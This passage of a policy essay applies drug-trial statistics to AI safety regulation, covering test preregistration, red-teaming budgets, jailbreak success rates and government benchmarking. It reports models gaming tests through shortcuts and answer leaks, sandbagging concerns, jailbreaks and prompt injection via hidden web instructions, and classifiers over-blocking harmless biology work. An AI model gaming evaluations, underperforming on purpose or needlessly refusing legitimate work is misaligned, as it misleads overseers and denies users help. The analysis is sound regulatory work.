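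The company must also finish its detailed statistical plan before unblinding and record when it did so. It can revise the plan one last time during what E9 calls the blind review, when statisticians examine the data after the last observation without knowing which treatment each patient received. They then decide how to handle outliers, exclusions and missing data. AI testers would find this step useful, because some problems appear only once the answers come in. If they found that 2 per cent of the answers were unreadable, they could write a rule for handling them before anyone knew how it would affect the score.

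Another set of rules deals with multiple comparisons. A useless drug tested on 20 independent endpoints, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false success, has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding on at least one. The company therefore has to choose one main endpoint or correct for the number of endpoints. No correction is needed if the drug must succeed on every endpoint. An AI rule that sets a separate limit for each of several hazards would likewise need no correction, because a model would have to meet every limit. But, as with the EU code's benchmarks, each extra test would make a good model more likely to fail by bad luck.

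In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that its drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. It must state a margin in advance, which is the largest loss of benefit that would be clinically acceptable, and then show with a confidence interval that the true loss is smaller. The FDA does not accept the absence of a significant difference as evidence of non-inferiority, because a very small trial can easily miss a real difference.

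The EU code's clause on "similarly safe or safer" models lacks exactly this kind of margin. Suppose a regulator sets one at 2 percentage points for harmful answers, and that the old and new models both have a true rate of 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating non-inferiority at the usual level of confidence, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.02² ≈ 1,860

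requests for each model, if their errors are independent.

Careless work helps the company in these trials, because most mistakes make two drugs look more alike. An inaccurate judge does the same to two models. If it flags 80 per cent of harmful answers and 20 per cent of harmless ones, it shrinks every true difference to 60 per cent of its size. A new model that is 3 points worse than the old one would then appear 1.8 points worse, and could fall within the 2-point margin. A plan for such a comparison should also set a minimum standard for the judge.

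### The five parts of a precise question

Two statisticians could follow E9 and still answer different questions. For example, when patients stop taking the drug or switch to another one, one statistician could count whatever happens to them afterwards, while the other could estimate what would have happened if no other drug had been available. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), requires the company to define its estimand, the exact quantity it wants to estimate, before it designs the trial. ICON's *Measuring the impact of ICH E9(R1) on UK research protocols* (2025) lists five attributes that the definition must cover, and each has a counterpart in a test of an AI model's safeguards.

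| Attribute | In a drug trial | In a safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | the drug, its dose and any other medicines allowed | the model version, system prompt and filters |
| Population | the patients the drug is meant for | the requests the limit is meant to cover, with their languages and jailbreaks |
| Endpoint | what doctors record for each patient | what the judge records for each request, and over how many attempts |
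| Intercurrent events | stopping the drug, switching to another, death | refusals, time-outs and unreadable answers |
| Summary measure | for instance, the difference in recovery rates | for instance, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer |

Intercurrent events are events after treatment starts that change what a measurement means or prevent it from being taken. ICH distinguishes them from missing data. If a patient stops taking a drug because it makes her sick, that is an intercurrent event, and it is evidence about the drug. If the clinic loses her results, they are missing data. A time-out in an AI test can be either. If users will face the same time limit, the time-out is part of how the product behaves. If the laboratory's server crashed, the answer is missing and the tester should send the request again.

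Suppose a developer must keep the rate at which its chatbot helps with online fraud below 5 per cent, and files the following plan. The system is version 4 of the chatbot, with the system prompt and filters that consumers will get. The population is fraud requests of the kinds listed in an annex, from which the regulator will draw 1,000 at random. The tester sends each request five times. The endpoint is whether any of the five answers gives usable help, as judged by a named model with a fixed prompt. Refusals, blocked answers and time-outs at the time limit users face count as harmless. After a technical fault, the tester repeats the request. Two people try to decode any unreadable answer, and it counts as harmful if they fail. The summary measure is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

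The judge finds a harmful answer for 38 requests and only harmless answers for 940. The other 22 requests produced no clearly harmful answer but at least one unreadable one. Some jailbreaks ask the model to encode its reply, so an unreadable answer may be nonsense or a working phishing page. The two decoders find harm in 6 of the 22 cases and none in 11, and leave 5 undecided.

| Treatment of the 22 requests | Failures | Measured rate | Result at a 5% limit |
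|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 38 of 1,000 | 3.8% | pass |
| Leave them out | 38 of 978 | 3.9% | pass |
| Decode them, and count failures to decode as harmful (the plan) | 49 of 1,000 | 4.9% | pass |
| Count them all as harmful | 60 of 1,000 | 6.0% | fail |

Without a plan, the developer could report 3.8 per cent and a critic 6.0 per cent, each with a respectable reason. The planned analysis gives 4.9 per cent, but the regulator still needs a decision rule for a score so close to the limit.

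The plan should also include a sensitivity analysis. ICH wants the company to keep the estimand fixed and vary the assumptions behind the estimate, preferably one at a time. One version, the tipping-point analysis, measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Here the limit allows 50 failures and the model has 49. If the judge missed harm in two more requests than it wrongly flagged, the model should have failed. That is a very small error for a judge that labelled 5,000 answers, so a regulator would have good reason to have people recheck a sample. Repeating the test with ten attempts per request would not be a sensitivity analysis, because it would change the estimand.

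### When a refusal counts as a success

A refusal is the desired result in the fraud test, but in a capability test it can hide a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether Astra could help novices create known biological threats. It reported each score twice, once unadjusted and once with refusals counted as successes.

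| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The rule changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and its adjusted score is equivalent to 54. If the raw score gave no credit for refusals or evasive answers, the difference of 16 is the number of those responses.

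The addendum describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and nearly all of them are useful here. Under the "treatment policy" strategy, the tester uses the observed result, including refusals, which gives 63 per cent. That measures how much an ordinary user gets from the released model by asking directly, which is closer to a measure of safeguards than of capability. Under a "composite" strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. A drug trial might count a patient who quits because of side effects as a treatment failure, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a success.

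SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. On the tacit-knowledge test, that would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. This resembles the "principal stratum" strategy, in which a trial looks only at patients who would, for instance, tolerate the drug. But ICH cautions against simply comparing the patients who stayed on each treatment, because the groups may differ. Similarly, two models that refuse different questions are scored on different sets of questions.

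A "hypothetical" strategy estimates what the score would have been without refusals. OpenAI does this in tests for its higher, "Critical" threshold by running a helpful-only version of the model. The method assumes that the two versions are equally capable apart from refusals, which may not be true. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, and OpenAI used the higher figure. The remaining strategy counts only what happens before the refusal. It would suit tasks for AI agents, where a model may complete half the steps before it refuses.

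OpenAI calls its adjusted scores a "conservative upper bound". Erring towards overstatement makes sense when attackers may get past the refusals. A tipping-point calculation also supports the verdict. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80 per cent, so it would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. It answered 86 per cent of the other questions correctly. It was therefore probably over the threshold, unless it mostly refused questions it would have got wrong.

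This rule makes a more cautious model look more dangerous. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. OpenAI reports that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. The adjusted scores are therefore a poor measure of how capability has changed from one model to the next. The EU code's clause on similar safety compares capability scores, so a developer that used this rule could lose the exemption by making its model refuse more.

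OpenAI had used the same rule in earlier system cards, so it did not invent it to suit Astra. The card is less clear about how the four tests combine. Three adjusted scores were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as having reached the "High" level as a precaution. Without the adjustment, two would have been above. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the tests as too easy, which would leave one score above its threshold and one below. Its conclusion may well be right in each case, but the card gives no rule for which combinations of scores would have led to a different one. E9 requires such a rule in the protocol of any trial with several primary endpoints.

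The card also reports that OpenAI was working on replacements for two of its "Critical" tests before it began testing Astra. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, but a dated public plan would let them check.

### What happened when heart trials had to register

Drug trials offer some evidence on whether advance commitment changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had publicly registered their outcomes in advance.

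Twelve of the 25 trials in the later group found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, about half of these trials could have reported a success, and the drop might have almost disappeared.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, so tougher comparison treatments do not explain it. Industry ties were common after 2000, but these should have produced more favourable results. A move to harder targets would not explain the whole drop, because it remains when trials of measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries are excluded. Those trials accounted for ten of the 17 early successes. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share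 with a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, by a count from the paper's tables.

The study still cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, approvals of new heart drugs have declined since about 1998, so there may have been fewer good drugs to test. Registration probably accounts for part of the drop, but these data don't show how much.

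Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared them for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to declare any changes. The trials correctly reported 76 per cent of their primary outcomes and 55 per cent of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials that needed a correction. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received.

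Some editors defended the changes. One reply, quoted in *COMPare*, was that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". The editors had a point, since plans can be wrong. OpenAI retired one of its biological tests partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of right answers from a variable name in the test software, and a rule against all changes would have kept that broken test in use. But Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct reporting and objected only to undeclared changes. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and declared both.

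These results concern journals, which have little power of enforcement and often lack the full plan. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial. A regulator that holds the plan, compares it with the report and can refuse approval is in a much stronger position. For AI in Europe, the AI Office would have that role.

### Registering an AI test

Proposals to do something similar for AI are recent and mostly voluntary. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) called for standards on hypothesis testing, sample size and statistical power in AI evaluations. They also cautioned that rigid standards could hold back a young field, and wanted an expert body to keep the standards up to date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further on timing, proposing that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and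 decision criteria after they finish developing a test but before they run it. They would also record the score they expect, so that they cannot later claim to have predicted a surprising result.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) applies the idea to thresholds. It argues that adjusting a threshold after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias, so it proposes checks that an AI system must pass before release and a registered protocol for evaluating those checks. The protocol would also make explicit the trade-off between blocking safe systems and releasing risky ones. The paper contains no results yet, so it is not known whether the scheme works in practice.

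The most obvious difficulty is that a developer can run a test in private before registering it. A large drug trial takes years, so a company can't secretly run it ten times first, but an AI test may take only an afternoon. A developer could try all twelve of Zhang's judge prompts and register the most lenient, already knowing that its model passes. The date on the registration would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the developer chose the prompt before seeing results.

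One research project avoided this by registering its analysis before the models it would test were released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result, in research that uses language models. The researchers first ran a pilot of 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with the criteria for including future models. They then ran the registered protocol on six models released after that date, so nobody could have tried the analysis on those models beforehand.

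A regulator could require the same order of events, with the plan due before the developer finishes training. This would constrain a developer less than it constrains outside researchers, because a developer can practise on unfinished versions of its model and adjust the training to suit the plan. The regulator could also draw new requests after registration, which would remove the benefit of a lucky set but would not correct for a lenient judge prompt. A deadline does not protect against choices like that, so the regulator has to examine and approve the plan itself. Drug regulators discuss the estimand and the main analysis with the company for much the same reason.

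Developers should also have to report every earlier run of the registered test, including runs on unfinished versions. ICH asks drug companies to label each analysis as planned in advance, added while the trial was still blinded, or added afterwards. The same labels would fit easily into the test reports that the EU code requires.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug trial usually has a control group. If the doctors who assess patients are too generous, they are too generous to both groups, and much of the error cancels out. A legal limit on harmful answers is an absolute number, so the judge's errors directly affect the score. Choosing the judge in advance stops the developer from exploiting those errors but does not remove them. Running an older model through the same test as a comparison would help, and is easier than recruiting a control group because both models can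 receive identical requests.

A drug company sells the same pill it tested, but AI developers keep changing their models after release. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. An AI test plan therefore has to specify which changes to the model, system prompt or filters would require a new test.

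Most of E9's strict rules are for establishing that a drug works, and its chapter on safety is much looser. FDA accepts there that the range of possible side effects is very large and unforeseen ones can always appear, so confirmatory trials rarely settle questions of safety. Companies have to report all adverse events, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them. Overlooking a real harm is usually a greater concern than a false alarm.

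AI safety tests look for harm, so they have at least as much in common with this chapter as with the rest of E9. A tester who notices halfway through that the model gives dangerous advice in a language the plan doesn't mention should not ignore it just because it wasn't in the plan. Unplanned findings should be able to justify blocking a model that passed the planned test, but never clearing one that failed. Similarly, drug trials generally need stronger evidence to stop early for a benefit than for a harm.

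An approved plan can be too easy even if the developer follows it exactly. A developer could register a test that sends each harmful request once, in plain words, and its model could pass without anyone having seriously tried to break its safeguards.

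## Fourth view: set the limit on the strongest realistic test

People who misuse a model aren't limited to the methods in a registered plan. On the fourth view, a safety limit should therefore apply to what a capable adversary could get out of the model, and the official test should include the best attack such a person could realistically mount.

Testing cars on a typical driving cycle makes sense because drivers do not try to raise their emissions. Similarly, if a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of a thousand convenient test prompts, that roughly predicts how often people who write similar prompts will get them. But someone who wants instructions for a poison does not choose prompts at random, and can keep trying.

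Successful attack methods also spread, and others can copy in a minute what may have taken the first person months to find. Prompt injection scales in a similar way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 points out that one instruction hidden on a public web page can compromise any AI agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a target.

### What the European code requires

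The EU's Code of Practice already contains much of this view. Appendix 3.2, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", meaning technical work to bring out the most that a model can do. The developer can tune the prompts, train the model further, or give it more computation, better tools or a better harness. The developer must also reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.

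The appendix sets two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario, and the test must match the setting in which people will use the model, including its tools. For example, a developer might describe a scenario in which a small group with one trained biologist tries to make a known toxin. The developer would then estimate what that group could do with the model and give its testers at least the same skills and resources. Appendix 3.3 also requires the developer to test safeguards against jailbreaks and attempts to train the protections away.

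The weakness is that the developer writes the scenario. Appendix 3.2 sets no minimum for the relevant misuse actor, so one company may assume a lone amateur and another a well-funded criminal group. The code's glossary does set a minimum for security, describing the outside hackers a developer must protect its systems against as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A group willing to spend that much to steal a model might well spend as much to get past its safeguards, so the AI Office could adopt the same description as a default for Appendix 3.2.

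That would be demanding. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, a third or less of the time the ten professionals would have. Testers can make up some of the difference because they get things attackers lack, such as versions of the model with few safeguards and access to its internal workings.

### How much the harness and the budget matter

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing a harness based on the claim that the evaluation is meant to support. To compare two models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To find out what one model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use. A standard harness may lack a feature that the model needs, so it can understate capability and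 miss what an adversary would find.

OpenAI tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. GPT-5.5 did better on them when the harness used compaction, which preserves important context during a long task. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token budget on its own cyber range from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound. A model that stays below a legal capability limit at 10 million tokens may therefore exceed it at 100 million.

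The same applies to safeguards. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, and they built a custom harness to strengthen it. Testing with simple prompts alone would have shown only how well the safeguards resisted simple prompts.

OpenAI warns that an excessive testing budget can also overstate how likely or severe a problem is. More effort can produce false successes too. METR, a research organisation, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

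### Why nobody can measure the worst case

In its purest form, the fourth view would limit the highest rate that any protocol could produce:

R\*(M) = max R(M, P), over all protocols P.

No test can compute R\*, because testers would have to try every possible attack. Each test gives a rate for one protocol, and R\* is at least as high. Leaving aside chance and the judge's errors, a test can therefore prove that a model is over the limit, but not that it is under.

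Anthropic's tests show how provisional a good result can be. It mainly uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that adapts to a model's responses. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, Shade did not succeed in any computer-use scenario, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy for the model and announced that it would develop stronger attacks. The next Opus model, 4.6, had the 78.6 per cent failure rate at 200 attempts that VentureBeat reported, and 57.1 per cent even with extra safeguards. A stronger attacker seems at least as likely an explanation as a more vulnerable model.

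A pure maximum would also reward developers for testing less. If one developer attacks its model for a week and another for three months, the second will usually find more failures and report the worse score. Because people keep discovering new attacks, a laboratory that repeats the test a year later may also get a different result for the same model.

Picking the highest measured rate also tends to overstate the true rate. Suppose testers try 20 attacks on 100 requests, and each attack truly succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score between 9 and 10 per cent on average, by chance. As the international network advises for tuning prompts, testers should choose the attack on one set of requests and report its success rate on another.

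### A limit stated at a budget

The safe industry solved a similar problem long ago. Every safe can be opened, so the American testing company UL rates safes by how long they resist skilled attackers with specified tools. A TL-15 safe withstands 15 minutes of working time, and a TL-30 safe withstands 30.

An AI rule can do the same by replacing the set of all protocols with those an attacker could carry out within a budget B:

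R_B(M) = max R(M, P), over protocols P that cost no more than B.

This rate cannot fall as B grows, so a limit is meaningful only if it specifies a budget. The simplest version is "at most x per cent within k attempts", where the percentage is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why the rule has to include k, the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. These figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. Anthropic's system card shows the benchmark's results in charts, and its separate figures for coding are much lower. On the tool-use benchmark, Opus 4.5 would meet a 5 per cent limit at one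 attempt, but its rate at a hundred attempts would be more than twelve times the limit.

The table compares these and some newer results with what the formula for independent, equally likely successes would predict from the one-attempt score.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
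| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 | 75% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The prediction is close for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts but far off at a hundred. The numbers themselves suggest why. Over the first ten attempts, the share of cases with no success fell from 100 to 66.4 per cent, which is equivalent to a success rate of about 4 per cent per attempt. Over the next ninety it fell only to 37.0 per cent, which is equivalent to

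1 − (37.0/66.4)^(1/90) ≈ 0.65 per cent

per attempt, presumably because the cases that remained were the hard ones. A regulator that scaled up the one-attempt score would have expected almost every case to fail by the hundredth attempt, when in fact more than a third held out.

A legal verdict should rest on a test at the budget named in the rule, rather than on an extrapolation from the later part of the curve. Under Feng and colleagues' model, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually shrinks the share of unbroken cases by a constant factor. That factor was about 0.56 between ten and a hundred attempts. If it stayed the same, attackers would succeed in about 79 per cent of cases within a thousand attempts, but this estimate rests on only two points.

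The newer results come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The company retired the older benchmark because its models were near the top of the scale. The replacement, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes and several developers, uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. The two benchmarks are not comparable, so the drop in attack success from 33.6 per cent within ten attempts to 2.0 per cent within fifteen does not measure progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Models differ widely on the new benchmark, where one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than fifteen against Opus 5. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the same test.

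Whether Opus 5 with extended thinking passes in coding also depends on how the results are aggregated. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56 per cent of all attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. Those successes were spread over 13 scenarios, or 32.5 per cent. In the computer-use tests, a similar 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded, but all the successes came from one scenario in 14. The model would pass a limit of 1 per cent of attempts in both settings. If the limit were instead a success in 10 per cent of scenarios within 200 attempts, the model would fail in coding and pass in computer use.

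Counting broken scenarios reliably, however, takes more scenarios than these tests include. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. That difference could easily be chance, yet under a limit of 25 per cent of scenarios, the model would have passed without the safeguards and failed with them.

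### What the budget has to include

A budget must specify more than the number of attempts, since 200 attempts by a novice and 200 by an expert are different tests. Naming the attacking tool is not enough either. When the models used extended thinking, Shade broke Opus 4.5 in 10.0 per cent of coding scenarios within 200 attempts and the later Opus 4.8 in 57.5 per cent. Because Shade's attacks keep improving, nobody can tell from those two figures which model is safer. As with an annexed test, the rule would need to specify a dated version of the attacker, or the hours and skills of a human team, and require older models to be retested after each change.

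The right budget depends on what real attackers can do. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive. These tests let the attacker practise on their scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target system and risks detection with every attempt.

Detection can matter a great deal. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5 per cent, and each failure has a d = 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance of ever succeeding from one account is

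p/(p + d − pd) ≈ 9 per cent,

compared with 63 per cent for 200 undisturbed attempts. But someone who can open ten accounts is back at 62 per cent. A developer that wants credit for closing accounts should therefore have to show how hard it is to open new ones, and the rule should count accounts as well as attempts. The credit should not extend to models that people can download and run themselves, because nobody is watching.

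Regulators can also express the budget in money. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, since a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs c, the average cost of a success is c/p. At Opus 5's rate in the coding test and €1 per attempt, that is about €180. The average doesn't show that no attempt succeeded in 27 of the scenarios, but a legislator can compare it with the money a plausible criminal would have.

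### When a single bypass triggers the law

A limit without a budget can in effect require perfection. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

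Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and shown how to exploit one of them. According to the company, every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its broader point is hard to dispute. Probably no model can be made fully robust to jailbreaks, so a rule triggered by a single successful jailbreak would eventually apply to every model.

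Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated CJS-0. Regulators could use such a scale to decide which successes count toward a budgeted limit, so that a harmless jailbreak would not weigh as much as one that produces a working cyberweapon.

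When a jailbreak is compared with existing tools, its score can fall as those tools improve. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that found a famous software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today. That is reasonable for one publicly known flaw, but if each developer may disregard whatever its rivals' models can already do, the permitted level of danger can rise with every release without anyone deciding to raise it. A regulator should keep the baseline fixed for a stated period and revise it openly.

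### The cost to everyone else

A developer can meet almost any limit on successful attacks by refusing more requests. After the export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic admits that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Much of this is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this zone a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That can still mean many false alarms. If the rate were 5 per cent and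 one session in 10,000 were malicious, the safeguards would interrupt 50,000 of every million sessions. At most 100 of those would be malicious, so at least 99.8 per cent of the interruptions would affect innocent people.

Biology was affected most. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Blocked users still got an answer from an older, less capable model. Biology is hard to police because the same work can serve helpful or harmful purposes. For instance, developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

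In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these interruptions by about 85 per cent. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company wrote detailed exemptions for harmless uses and checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. If the new rules hold up against determined attackers, most of the earlier blocking had added very little safety. The change also suggests that a strict attack limit disrupts ordinary users most in the first months after a release, before the developer has learned which requests to block.

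A rule based on the strongest realistic test should therefore also cap the refusal of legitimate requests, as the Chinese standard does. In tests of its coding agent, for example, Anthropic sent each model 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, ten times each. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37 per cent of the malicious requests and helped with 91.55 per cent of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused 89.00 per cent and helped with 99.82 per cent. If a rule required only that models refuse 90 per cent of malicious requests, Sonnet 5 would pass and Opus 5 would fail. Yet in 610 tests of each kind, Sonnet 5 refused only about 20 more malicious requests than Opus 5, and it failed to help with about 50 more legitimate ones. If the rule also required help with at least 95 per cent of legitimate requests, both models would fail. Mythos 5, at 90.25 and 99.64 per cent, would pass, although with so few distinct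 requests, its lead over Opus 5 on the malicious ones may be due to chance.

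## Fifth view: keep the test in the regulator's hands

Anthropic chose those 122 requests, ran the test on its own models and published the results. Supporters of the fifth view think no developer should do all three when legal consequences depend on the score. They want the state to choose, keep and run the test, while the developer only hands over the model.

Each of the other views leaves the developer some way to influence its score, whether by training for a published test, choosing lenient criteria, practising before it registers a plan or assuming a weak attacker. A regulator that keeps the test to itself makes all of this much harder, because a developer can't tune a model to unseen questions or choose the most favourable judge prompt. Scores also become comparable, since the same examiner applies the same protocol to every model.

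Another argument for this view is that publishing a realistic hacking test would give attackers a list of things to try. Such a test should include the flaws and techniques that serious attackers use, and some of these are known only to intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency can also judge better than a developer whether a model adds anything to what hostile states can already do.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

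The United States has gone furthest in this direction. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

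The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials. Grammatically, the phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both.

A developer with a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help select them. Just Security points out that the order does not expressly state what the access is for. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU code gives as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer for it.

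This part of the order does not bar any model from release and expressly creates no licensing requirement. The threshold only brings a model into a voluntary process. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), objects that the label is not voluntary, because the NSA assigns it through a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. His objection holds for models already on sale, which the agency can test as any customer could. Before release, the agency generally needs the developer's cooperation to run a benchmark. Its deputy director has asked for access to "all the models" but did not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

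Developers may still feel they have little choice. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then got clearance for a broad launch in July. Both episodes came before the framework was complete, so they are poor evidence of what designation as a covered model entails, though they suggest what a developer might fear if it declined to take part.

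### What is public since the August deadline

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it does not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the voluntary framework, which covers confidentiality, security and the terms of government access, but an official told Axios that this did not oblige the White House to broadcast it.

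Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about meetings at the White House. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the review, developers would have to restrict employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release. This is sensible because a score for an early version may not apply to the finished product.

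The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never meant for Chinese models. Yet the case for testing before release is, if anything, stronger for open models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

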